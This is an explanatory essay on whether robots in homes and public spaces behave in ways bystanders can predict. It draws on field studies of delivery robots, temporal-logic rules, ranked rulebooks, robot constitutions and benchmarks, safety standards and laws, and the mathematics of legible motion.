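# Legibility of robot behavior to bystanders in homes and public spaces

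## What bystanders know about a robot, and what "predictable" means

Mobile robots now carry food along city sidewalks, mop airport floors and work in private homes. Most of the people they pass did not buy them, set them up or choose to encounter them. Researchers in human-robot interaction use "legibility" to mean how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's intent from its behavior. Engineers often try to make robots dependable by writing explicit rules for them. Whether a robot that follows rules is also legible depends on what the people nearby know and on what "predictable" means.

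An encounter on an English street shows the difficulty. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed Starship Technologies delivery robots, which are six-wheeled boxes about knee height that weigh some 35 kilograms. In one clip, a window cleaner working on the pavement notices a robot coming, stops and makes room for it. A person let through like this would normally speed up a little, but the robot slows down. The cleaner says "Come on, then", then "hurry up", and gives it a little kick. The researchers can only guess why the robot slowed down, though the narrowed path may have been the cause.

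### What the deployer knows

The deployer, the person or company that put the robot to work and can configure it, knows much more about the robot than the window cleaner does. The deployer knows its task, rules and limits, who is currently in charge of it, and how to stop it.

Bystanders may not even know what task a robot is doing. In a pilot that the City of Pittsburgh ran in 2021 with the startup Kiwibot, residents placed 9 orders, and the company simulated another 1,400 by sending out robots without cargo so that people would meet them. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 25 hours of observation, points out that pedestrians could not tell a real delivery from a simulated one. People came up with their own explanations. A woman at a bus stop believed the robot carried pizza, and a house painter had heard that it brought mail from the post office.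 A construction worker complained that it went up and down the street all day without making a delivery, which was very likely true, since almost all the trips were simulated.

A robot's rules are harder still to see, even when they are simple. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots in Seoul that clear their path with a car horn or a polite recorded voice. They watched the robots closely and noticed that the horn sounds only when a person is in the way. The robots don't honk or play a message for a banner, a delivery box, a dog or another robot. A pedestrian who meets one robot once hears the horn but doesn't learn the rule.

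*Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the Starship robots in Tallinn, gives their top speed as 6 kilometers per hour and lists twelve cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors among their equipment. Someone standing on the pavement can see the robot's body and perhaps some of the cameras, but not its limits, such as how wide a gap it needs before it will drive through at full speed.

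Another of the Pittsburgh construction workers asked, "Is someone controlling that?" In Seoul, people often do control the robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes field operators who follow the robots in casual clothes and face masks, using smartphones and controllers to adjust the robots' routes and speed. The operators hide in nearby buildings when a customer comes to collect an order. The researchers call this "staged autonomy", and it encourages passers-by to think the robot is operating on its own.

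An operator can stop the robot with a controller, but a bystander has to stand in its way. When children in Pittsburgh did this, the robots stopped, and the smallest child in one family asked, "Why did it stop?!" Bystanders can't rely on this method, because the pilot's record of incidents includes a collision with a seated café customer.

At the end of August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago found a cluster of robots from the company Coco on the sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an error caused several robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station. The runner could not have learned this from anything on the sidewalk. The company presumably had not foreseen the error either, so a deployer's advantage over bystanders is partly that it can find out afterward what happened.

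Customers and shop staff know less than the company but more than the runner, because they have an app. Pelikan and colleagues observe that other people on the street must make sense of the robot from its behavior alone. One remedy is to print more information on the robot. The Pittsburgh robots carried a QR code that led to a city web page about the pilot, but it was on the top surface, so people had to stand directly over a stationary robot to scan it, and the researchers saw nobody do so. Høystad (2026), in *FIT Guidelines*, a design booklet from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asks designers to show who owns the robot, whom to call, what it is for and roughly where it is going. In a survey of 62 people, pictures of robots that followed the guidelines scored better on acceptance and made purpose and ownership clearer. This information is useful, but the participants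 were rating images, and a company name on the lid would not have told the window cleaner why the robot slowed down.

### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander is a person near a robot who did not deploy it and did not seek to interact with it. The idea predates sidewalk delivery robots. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, were developing a way to evaluate the bystander's role. In 2020, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues proposed the more technical term "incidentally copresent persons" (InCoPs) for people who "find themselves in coincidental presence with robots" (quoted in Dobrosovestnova).

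According to Dobrosovestnova, the group needed a new name because the field, like the study of human-computer interaction, had long centered on the user. Most of its experiments treated people as interchangeable subjects who engage with a robot in a laboratory, which left out anyone merely walking past. Commercial delivery robots made the omission obvious, because nearly everyone they meet is a passerby. Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces* that spontaneous encounters have since become a central interest for researchers, though Høystad wrote in August 2026 that the group had received relatively little attention.

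Pelikan and colleagues argue that people on a street are "incidental" only from the point of view of the robot's designer. The window cleaner, for example, was already there to clean windows when the robot arrived. Their objection doesn't change who counts as a bystander, but it corrects the assumption that bystanders are idle and have attention to spare.

Bystanders also differ in how much practice they get with a robot. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) studied cleaning robots in an airport because passengers there meet a particular machine once and have to manage with ordinary competence and general expectations. A street sweeper in Seoul passes the same robots every working day and can learn their habits. Residents of a home have a similar advantage over their guests. Bystanders have in common that they have not opted in and have no training, as the robotics organization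 MassRobotics says of people around public robots.

### What produces the next movement

Several quite different kinds of control could have slowed the robot beside the window cleaner.

A state machine is a list of modes, such as driving, waiting at a curb and calling for help, and the conditions for switching between them. The robot is in one mode at a time. An engineer might add a slow mode for narrow passages, which the robot enters whenever the free width drops below a set value.

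A program with priority-ordered plans attaches a condition to each plan and repeatedly runs the highest-ranked plan whose condition currently holds. If keeping clear of people outranks making up lost time, a late robot will still move slowly past a person at the wall.

Logical constraints are conditions that must hold throughout a trip, such as the robot never moving faster than a crawl within half a meter of a person, or never entering a crossing before the signal changes. A planner searches for a movement that satisfies every constraint. Usually many movements do, and the planner picks the one that uses the least time or energy. Someone who read the constraints would therefore learn more about what the robot will avoid than about which movement it will make.

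These are all forms of rule-based control, in which explicit, human-written conditions and priorities decide or limit what the robot does. Rules in a prompt are a less clear case, because people write them but no program executes them line by line. Engineers give the large AI model that directs the robot a list of behavior rules in ordinary language, sometimes called a robot constitution. The model computes its output from the rules, the task and the camera images together, and the output may not follow the rules.

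Engineers train a learned policy on data, such as recordings of people steering the robot, rather than writing its rules by hand. The policy learns to map sensor readings to suitable actions. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes images and an instruction in words and outputs movements, in some versions along with a written plan. When a robot with a learned policy slows down, its software may contain no condition that anyone could identify as the reason.

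Finally, a remote operator may be steering. Working robots often combine several kinds of control. Dobrosovestnova describes the Starship robots as mostly autonomous, with human operators who can take over in critical situations. In a typical combination, a learned component might detect people, a state machine select the mode, a constraint cap the speed, and a human step in when the robot gets stuck. The rule "slow down near people" is then only as dependable as the component that detects them. All of these arrangements look the same to a bystander, who sees only the robot slowing down.

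### Three meanings of "predictable"

An engineer who calls a robot predictable may mean that its behavior is verifiable. The engineer has a specification of what the robot must, may and must not do, and a model of the robot and its surroundings. A proof or an exhaustive check then shows that the robot never departs from the specification in the model. This is a property of the design and doesn't depend on an observer, but it holds only as far as the model is right. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a robot that braked so hard while crossing some floor markings that its back wheels left the ground and a pedestrian behind it nearly ran into it. If the markings triggered the braking and the engineers' model did not include them, their check would not have covered that stop.

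In the narrower, technical sense, a robot is predictable if an observer who already knows its goal, such as reaching the café door, can foresee its path and speed.

Legibility involves the opposite inference, in which the observer has to work out the goal from the beginning of a movement. Pedestrians do much of this with each other through eye contact and body language. *Robots Among Us* notes that these are useless with delivery robots, so people are unsure how the robots will move next.

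Roboticists have exact formulas for predictability and legibility, and the two can conflict. Suppose two doors stand side by side at the far end of a lobby and the robot is going to the left one. Anyone who knows this will expect a straight path, but for the first few meters a straight path fits either door. Swinging out to the left early shows the destination sooner but departs slightly from the path that person expects. Brown and colleagues mention curved paths as one way to let people recognize where a robot is heading.

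An invented rule might make the robot on the pavement slow to 0.3 meters per second whenever the free width is below 1.2 meters. The engineers can check every combination of width and speed and find no exception, so the behavior is verifiable. But it was not predictable to the window cleaner, who could see that the robot had to get past and so expected it to use the gap promptly. It was not legible either, because a robot that slows down in front of somebody may be about to pass, give way, stop for a customer or wait for help, and all of these begin the same way. Brown and colleagues describe a similar "halting problem" with self-driving cars, in which a car stops and other drivers cannot tell whether it is yielding to them. Under the invented rule, the cleaner's courtesy also makes no difference unless it widens the passage to at least 1.2 meters, a threshold that nobody on the pavement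 can see.

Conversely, a remote operator might have driven the robot through the gap just as the cleaner expected, without anyone having verified anything.

### The question and four answers to it

If the cleaner had known the rule, the slowing would not have been surprising. So rules might help bystanders after all, if bystanders can learn them, if they depend on things bystanders can see, and if they accurately describe what the robot does. Does controlling a robot by explicit rules let the people near it predict what it will do?

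Supporters of rules think people can learn to predict a robot that follows a few fixed, public rules, as they learn what to expect at a traffic light. Advocates of intent-showing motion think a robot's movement should reveal its goal early to people who have never heard of any rule. Others would add explicit signals of the robot's next action, such as lights, sounds, text or projections on the ground. Those who favor mutual adjustment think people and robots become predictable to each other by responding to what the other has just done, and that no announcement or rulebook can replace this.

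The four views also divide the work of adapting differently between robots and people. MassRobotics holds that robots in public space must be the ones to adapt. But Cheon and Shin found that people on the sidewalks of Seoul consistently gave way to the robots.

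## The case for rules

A pedestrian crosses in front of cars stopped at a red light without knowing anything about their drivers. She relies on a rule that the drivers also learned, that the police enforce, and that applies to every make of car. Supporters of rule-based control want people to be able to rely on rules in the same way around robots.

A deployer can publish a rule, and engineers can check the software against it, before the robot goes out. If the robot breaks the rule, a city or a court can hold the deployer to a definite standard. Most importantly, a person who has learned the rule from one robot knows what to expect from every robot bound by it. People can know a rule before they meet the robot, whereas a curve in its path or a light on its lid helps only someone who is looking at it. The window cleaner on the pavement would have had little reason to say "hurry up" if every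 delivery robot in England slowed down beside people and everybody knew it.

### The argument in law

Legal theorists worked out much of this argument long before anyone applied it to machines. In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Hayek (1944) wanted governments to act under "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee how officials would use their powers and plan accordingly. He compared such rules to the Highway Code, which regulates how people drive but leaves them to choose where they go. He pointed out that it doesn't matter whether everyone drives on the left or on the right. The rule is useful because it lets drivers predict each other, which requires it to apply in every case, even when it seems unjust.

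Suppose a delivery robot stops for three seconds at every driveway. Stopping at an empty driveway wastes time, so an engineer will be tempted to let the robot skip the stop whenever its sensors detect nobody there. But then a person backing a car out can no longer count on the robot to stop, because stopping depends on whether it has detected the car.

Hayek preferred rigid rules because an authority that decides each case on its full circumstances is unpredictable to people who don't know those circumstances. A robot that computes the best movement from everything its cameras and radar pick up is similarly unpredictable, since a passerby would need the same data to foresee what it will do. Hayek was writing about governments with coercive power, which a sidewalk robot lacks, but this part of his argument depends only on what the affected person can know.

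The law professor Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) and *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterward. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a judge to decide which ones those are. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to study the substances first, but they are easier to consult and people comply with them more. Since lawmakers do this work only once, rules do best where the same situation comes up often.

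Passing a pedestrian is one of the most frequent situations a sidewalk robot meets, so on Kaplow's reasoning it is worth writing a rule for it, such as "Stay below one meter per second within a meter of a person," instead of relying on a standard such as "Pass people with due care." For rare situations, such as meeting a marching band, the standard may have to suffice.

Kaplow also points out that people learn a rule only if learning it is worth their while, which is a problem for rules meant to help bystanders. In his example, most drivers ignore complicated rules about which routes trucks may take with hazardous cargo, while the few who regularly haul such cargo study them. This matters little in law, because the people bound by the rules are the ones who learn them. A robot's rules bind its deployer, but a pedestrian who may be near the robot for only ten seconds is supposed to use them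 to predict what it will do. The legal argument therefore favors a few coarse rules common to all robots over a long, finely adjusted set for each company. It also gives little support to a deployer whose rules exist only in its own code, because Kaplow considers a command rule-like to the extent that the people concerned understand its content in advance, regardless of its wording.

### Published rules for AI models

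Companies that make conversational AI models have recently had to choose between rules and judgment too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company publishes a long document on how its models should behave instead of just training them to be "helpful and safe". A public text lets people tell whether a surprising behavior is a bug or a feature. Specific guidance makes the model behave more consistently across similar requests. Published rules also restrain the company, since it has to make any change explicit. If a robot company published the speed at which its robots pass people, it would likewise have to announce any increase, and people used to the old speed would at least have a chance of hearing about it.

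The Model Spec lets users and developers override defaults but not hard rules. A bystander could therefore rely more on a robot's hard rules than on its defaults, which a deployer might have changed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from lists of rules. When it announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it granted that specific rules and bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It keeps a few, called hard constraints, for especially high-stakes behavior. But it warned that models may follow rules too rigidly or apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Most of the constitution therefore explains reasons, so that the model can use judgment in new situations. Even a company that mostly chose the alternative thus concedes that rules have these advantages, and its approach fits Kaplow's division between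 frequent and rare situations fairly well.

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. A bystander needs a short document written for people.

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always behave as the Model Spec and the constitution describe. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead. Still, outsiders can compare a model's behavior with a written text. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes how researchers divided Anthropic's 30,000-word document into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it were much less likely to break them than older models.

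### Rules as formulas

Engineers have to state a rule unambiguously before they can check a robot against it. Many use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that a temporal logic formula describes a sequence of states, whereas an ordinary condition describes a single moment. The tutorial gives the example of a mobile robot that has to visit the kitchen every hour and all the other rooms every two hours.

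*From Language to Logic* (2026), a proposal for adding human safety rules to robot navigation, includes a very simple formula:

G[0,∞) (speed < 3 km/h)

The letter G stands for "globally" and means that the condition after it holds at every moment of the period in brackets, which starts now, at time zero, and has no end. The whole formula means that from now on, the robot always moves at less than 3 kilometers per hour, which is slower than most people walk.

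A rule about pedestrians takes a little more. An engineer might write:

G[0,∞) (distance to nearest person < 1 m → F[0,2] (speed < 0.5 m/s))

The arrow means "if the part before it is true, so is the part after it". F stands for "finally" and means that its condition holds at some moment in the period, here within the next two seconds. The formula requires that whenever a person is less than a meter away, the robot's speed drops below half a meter per second at some point in the next two seconds. A robot that braked for an instant and then sped up again would satisfy it, so an engineer who wanted the robot to stay slow would have to add another G inside the F.

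Before deployment, engineers can use a program called a model checker to check such a formula exhaustively against a model of the robot. During operation, the planner can reject movements that would violate the formula, and a monitor can record whether the robot complies. In signal temporal logic, the version that handles measured quantities such as speed, the monitor can also compute the margin by which the robot met or broke the rule. A robot whose speed peaked at 2.6 kilometers per hour stayed under the 3-kilometer limit by 0.4, and one that peaked at 3.5 exceeded it by 0.5. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, lists this measure, known as robustness, among the advantages of temporal logic. A city could ask a deployer for these figures, which would be much harder to produce for a promise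 to be careful.

The same survey describes how researchers have translated parts of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, into formulas about safe distances and overtaking. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites similar work for intersections and for ships. On roads, this comes close to what supporters of rules hope for, because the software can contain the same law that people studied for their driving test. Sidewalks have few such written rules. People pass each other there mostly by habit and courtesy, so somebody would first have to decide on a rule and then teach it to the public.

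The public would read a rule as a sentence, which can differ in meaning from the formula behind it. *RepV* (2025), a method for checking robots' plans, comes with 30 navigation rules in plain English, each tied to a formula. Six of the sentences share a single formula, including "Let pedestrians pass first" and "Slow down and let pedestrians cross safely". Only the second mentions slowing down, so the formula can't match both exactly. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether people can work out a robot's behavior from the formulas themselves.

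### Ranked rules

A robot can't always satisfy all of its rules at once. When it can't, a planner that treats every rule as absolute finds no permitted movement, and nobody can tell from the rules what the robot will do next. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, addressed this problem in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

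In a rulebook, a rule is a way of scoring possible outcomes, where an outcome is the whole course of events, including what everyone else on the road does. A score of zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 kilometers per hour, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent over the limit. They consider a score of 0 for staying under the limit and 1 for exceeding it of little practical use, because slowing down again soon wouldn't improve the score of a car that had to exceed the limit for a good reason. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake as hard as it can.

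The designers then rank the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule ranks either above or below every other, the planner compares the outcomes on the top rule and moves down to the next only to break a tie, as when sorting words alphabetically.

Take an invented delivery robot with three rules, in this order:

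1. Keep at least half a meter away from people. (Score: seconds spent closer than that.)
2. Stay out of the roadway. (Score: seconds spent in it.)
3. Arrive on time. (Score: seconds of delay.)

The robot reaches a spot where a tree narrows the sidewalk and a woman is standing beside the tree, talking on the phone. The planner finds three options: squeeze past her, drop off the curb and go around the tree by the road, or wait a few meters back until she leaves, which it estimates will take a minute. A second situation is the same, except that a man with a stroller is coming up behind the robot. If the robot stays where it is, he will have to pass it with only 20 centimeters between them.

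| Option | Rule 1: too close to a person | Rule 2: in the roadway | Rule 3: delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the woman | 4 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Go around by the road | 0 s | 6 s | 5 s |
| Wait, with nobody else coming | 0 s | 0 s | 60 s |
| Wait, with the stroller coming | 3 s | 0 s | 60 s |

In the first situation, squeezing past breaks rule 1. Taking the road and waiting both comply with it, so the robot uses rule 2 to choose between them and waits. In the second situation, waiting also breaks rule 1. Only taking the road complies, so the robot drives off the curb.

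This may look erratic to someone who doesn't know the ranking, since the robot sits still for no obvious reason and then suddenly heads into the road. But the robot won't enter the road to save time, only to give a person room, so a bystander who knows the ranking could have predicted both the wait and the move, at least roughly, from what was visible on the sidewalk.

Ranking makes the robot easier for bystanders to predict than the common practice of adding up weighted penalties. Suppose the engineers had made each second in the road count as much as 20 seconds of delay. Going around would then count as 125 seconds of delay, so the robot would wait if it expected the woman to leave in one minute and take to the road if it expected her to need three. Nobody on the sidewalk could know either the weight or the estimate. Under the ranking, no delay is long enough to justify the road. The drawback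 is the rigidity that Hayek was willing to accept. If the woman sets up a flower stall there, the robot will wait until somebody comes to move it.

Ranking the rules also makes value judgments explicit. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane. It crosses a double line to avoid the obstacle because the rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line. If there is an oncoming car in the other lane, both choices end in a collision. A rulebook that gives avoiding collisions the car causes higher priority than avoiding collisions others cause will keep the car in its lane, where it hits the obstacle. People may well dislike that answer, but they can see it and object before the car is on the road. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set such priorities after public discussion, with local rules added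 for each region.

Rulebooks do not have to settle everything, though, and their inventors consider this a strength, approving of the maxim "good specifications specify little". Designers may leave two rules unranked, such as keeping in lane and keeping well clear of obstacles, and let each manufacturer choose. If lane keeping ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and passes close to a parked truck. If clearance ranks higher, it crosses the line to leave more room. Both cars conform to the same published rulebook. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some numbers from data, including the minimum clearance, so that cars fit in with local driving culture. This probably improves driving, but someone who has read the rulebook still won't know how close the car will come.

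### Robot constitutions

Formulas and scores work for things that a robot can measure, but it is much harder to write a formula for the rule that a robot shouldn't hand a knife to a toddler. In a robot constitution, engineers can simply put that rule into words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind project in which AI models wrote constitutions from examples of things going wrong.

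The team began with video frames of ordinary homes and offices. A model that handles images and text proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. For each new picture, the first model wrote several contexts, harmless and harmful instructions, and rules that would prevent the harm. One rule, written for a picture with a chainsaw, was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

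A merging step then assembled the rules into a constitution, adding a rule only if it wasn't already covered and caused no ethical conflict. In a further step, auto-amending, a model invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, wrote an amendment to fix it, and repeated the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots to injure people, might stop a robot from performing surgery that would save a patient's life. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

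To test the results, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, partly from the same kind of altered pictures and partly from injury reports by American emergency departments. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people judged about half of them. A model reads a constitution and a situation and answers whether an instruction violates the constitution. Its score, the alignment rate, is the share of its answers that match human judgments of which instructions are undesirable. In an "adversary" version, the team prompts the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

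The team compared 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. These are four of the results:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

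The last row has the best average, but in normal use it beats having no constitution by only about four points. Most of its advantage comes from the adversary test, where the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The difference between the Three Laws and the longer texts is more informative. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because the model needs less judgment to apply them. A model with a distorted sense of good and bad can still tell whether an instruction breaks the rule "Do not exit the fenced area". A bystander could apply that rule just as easily, which favors specific rules generally.

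But the winning constitution is as long as a short novel, and the researchers call it very long for people to read and analyze. Some of the shorter rules are as open-ended as legal standards. One generated constitution includes the line "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". It gives no speed or distance, so the model has to decide what people will find predictable. Models can also misread plain rules. In a live demonstration, one objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

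The 84.3% alignment rate measures agreement about which instructions a robot should refuse, but doesn't measure how a robot moves or what the people around it expect. Later versions of the benchmark come somewhat closer to physical behavior. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) gave models explicit limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that they could safely handle. The September 2025 models broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning and extra training on such limits both improved the results.

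Parada (2026) announced the successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, on July 30 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether a reasoning model, which directs a second model that moves the robot, refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the company's new reasoning model beat its predecessor and other leading models on following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. People could learn that rule by watching the robot for a minute, and the rule would hold for strangers as well as for the owner. However, the official model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, such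 as in healthcare or transportation.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of testing, which centers on rule following and yes-or-no judgments, doesn't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Its own benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences. The objection also matters for prediction, because when a robot meets a hazard that no rule mentions, its behavior depends on the model's understanding. Even a person who has memorized the entire constitution then has no basis for predicting what the robot will do.

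### What standards and laws require robots to show

The legal argument holds only if someone makes the rules public. Existing standards and laws do this only partly, and they are often written for people other than bystanders.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is the most explicit about bystanders. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems in numbered levels, with separate scales for users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A designer who uses the standard therefore can't count a good owner's manual as transparency toward bystanders.

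The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is binding and, as adopted, applies from January 2027. Its section on ergonomics requires manufacturers, where relevant, to design a machine with any level of autonomy to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and to communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". The duty to communicate covers only operators, defined as those who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The regulation has a broader term, "exposed person", for anyone in a machine's danger zone, but doesn't use it in this requirement. A hospital robot would therefore have to communicate its plans to a nurse who operates it but not to a visitor in the corridor.

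ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, was first published in 2014 and deals mainly with preventing physical harm. The information it requires from manufacturers is largely markings and manuals for the people who use and service the robot. The safety requirements also protect bystanders, such as dinner guests, who are unlikely to see the manual.

Sidewalk laws do give the public some information about robots, mostly about who is responsible for them and how they should behave. In 2017 Virginia became the first American state to pass a law on delivery robots. The law requires a visible plate with the owner's name, contact information and an identification number. A pedestrian can learn from it whom to call, but not what the robot will do next. Pennsylvania's 2020 law requires the robots to yield to pedestrians, which is the sort of simple, general rule that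 supporters have in mind. It also limits them to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks, or about 19 kilometers per hour. The Starship robots in Tallinn have a top speed of 6 kilometers per hour, so a pedestrian who knew the Pennsylvania limit would expect a similar robot to be about three times as fast as it is.

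## The case for motion that shows intent

Pedestrians who meet a delivery robot in Pennsylvania can usually see it move, though few have read the state's law about it. Advocates of intent-showing motion build on this, arguing that a robot is predictable when the person watching can work out what it will do. Because that depends on the person's reasoning as much as on the robot's software, they say engineers should put a model of the observer into the robot's planner.

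Robots already use models of physics to plan how they move. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) argues that robots among people also need models of cognition because people, unlike other moving obstacles, draw conclusions about what a robot is doing and act on them. A planner without such a model can find a path that avoids everyone but leaves them unsure where the robot is going.

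Robots can follow rules and still show their intent. An advocate of intent-showing motion would have the planner pick, from the movements the rules permit, the one that shows people soonest where the robot is going, even if another is more efficient.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued that legible motion, which makes a robot's intentions clear, is different from predictable motion, which matches what people expect. The two properties often contradict each other, they argued, although engineers had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa explain the difference with handwriting in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). Friends who opened your diary would expect your everyday scrawl, even though it is hard to read,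 and would be surprised to find your most careful handwriting, even though it is easier to read.

Psychologists distinguish two inferences that correspond to legibility and predictability. Legibility depends on inferring a goal from an action, as when somebody sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder and infers that he wants coffee. Predictability depends on the reverse inference, so somebody who already knows that he wants coffee expects him to pour the beans. Bystanders seldom know a robot's goal, so legibility is more useful to them than to a customer waiting for a delivery.

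To calculate either property, engineers need a cost function, which gives every possible path a number, C, that is lower for more efficient paths. Experiments suggest that people, even infants, expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, and that this expectation extends to robots. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use a function that adds up the squared speed along the path, so a straight path at a steady pace has the lowest C. C has to describe what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimize, which may not be what its engineers programmed it to minimize.

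Observers won't be astonished by a path that is slightly longer than it needs to be. The model therefore treats costly paths as possible but exponentially less probable:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The left side is the probability of the path given the goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The most predictable path is the one with the highest probability, which is the lowest-cost path to the goal.

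For legibility, the observer has seen only the beginning of the path and has to work backward. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability the observer gave each goal before the robot moved. If nothing favored any of them, all the goals start out equally probable. The other factor measures how well the movement fits the goal. To calculate it, Dragan and Srinivasa add the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of continuing to the goal, then compare the total with the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. A goal becomes improbable if the path so far would be a large detour on the way to it. Legible motion makes the probability of the true goal as high as possible.

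The motion should also reveal the robot's goal early, since a bystander gains little from learning the destination when the robot arrives. The legibility score therefore averages the true goal's probability over the whole trip, with more weight on earlier moments. One suitable weight is the time remaining, so the seconds of a four-second trip might get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A path that holds the observer's belief in the true goal at 0.5 for the first second and at 0.9 from then on would score 0.74. A path that doesn't raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 until the last second would score 0.54.

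Sometimes the most predictable path is also the most legible. In a corridor with a goal at each end, driving straight toward one end makes no sense for a robot going to the other. Predictability and legibility conflict when the goals are close together, because an efficient path to one is also nearly efficient for the other. To rule out the wrong goal, the robot has to move in a way that would be inefficient for reaching it, and this usually makes its path to the right goal less efficient too.

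### Two doors in a lobby

The robot bound for the left of the two lobby doors can show this in numbers. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use a version of the model that is easy to work out by hand:

P(goal) ∝ exp(−cost/λ)

The cost here is the total for the whole trip if the robot were going to that goal, including the part it has already driven. The parameter λ (lambda) stands for the observer's inattention. An observer with a low λ draws firm conclusions from small differences in cost. As λ grows, the observer becomes less able to tell the goals apart, until all seem equally likely.

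Suppose the doors are equally far away and the observer has no reason to favor either. The robot heads straight for the left door. After a few meters, the observer can see that the trip's cost will be 1.0 if the robot is going left and 1.2 if it is going right, since going right would now need a small course correction. For an attentive observer with λ = 0.5, the left door gets a weight of exp(−2.0), or about 0.135, and the right door gets exp(−2.4), or about 0.091. The left door's share is 0.135/(0.135 + 0.091), or about 0.60, which is only slightly better than chance.

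If the robot swings out to the left at the start, the trip to the left door has a cost of 1.3, and a trip to the right door would have a cost of 2.3.

| Path | Cost if going left | Cost if going right | P(left), attentive (λ = 0.5) | P(left), inattentive (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Exaggerated | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

When the two goals are equally likely, the observer's inference depends only on the gap between the costs. The detour adds 0.3 to the robot's trip but widens the gap from 0.2 to 1.0, so the attentive observer becomes fairly sure that the robot is going to the left door. The detour is worse for a customer who already knows that the robot is coming to the left door. With the same λ of 0.5, it is only about 55% as probable to her as the direct path.

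In the last column, the confidence of someone looking at a phone rises only from 0.52 to 0.62. To make that person as sure as the attentive observer, the robot would have to widen the gap to 4.0, which would take a very conspicuous detour.

### What observers made of it

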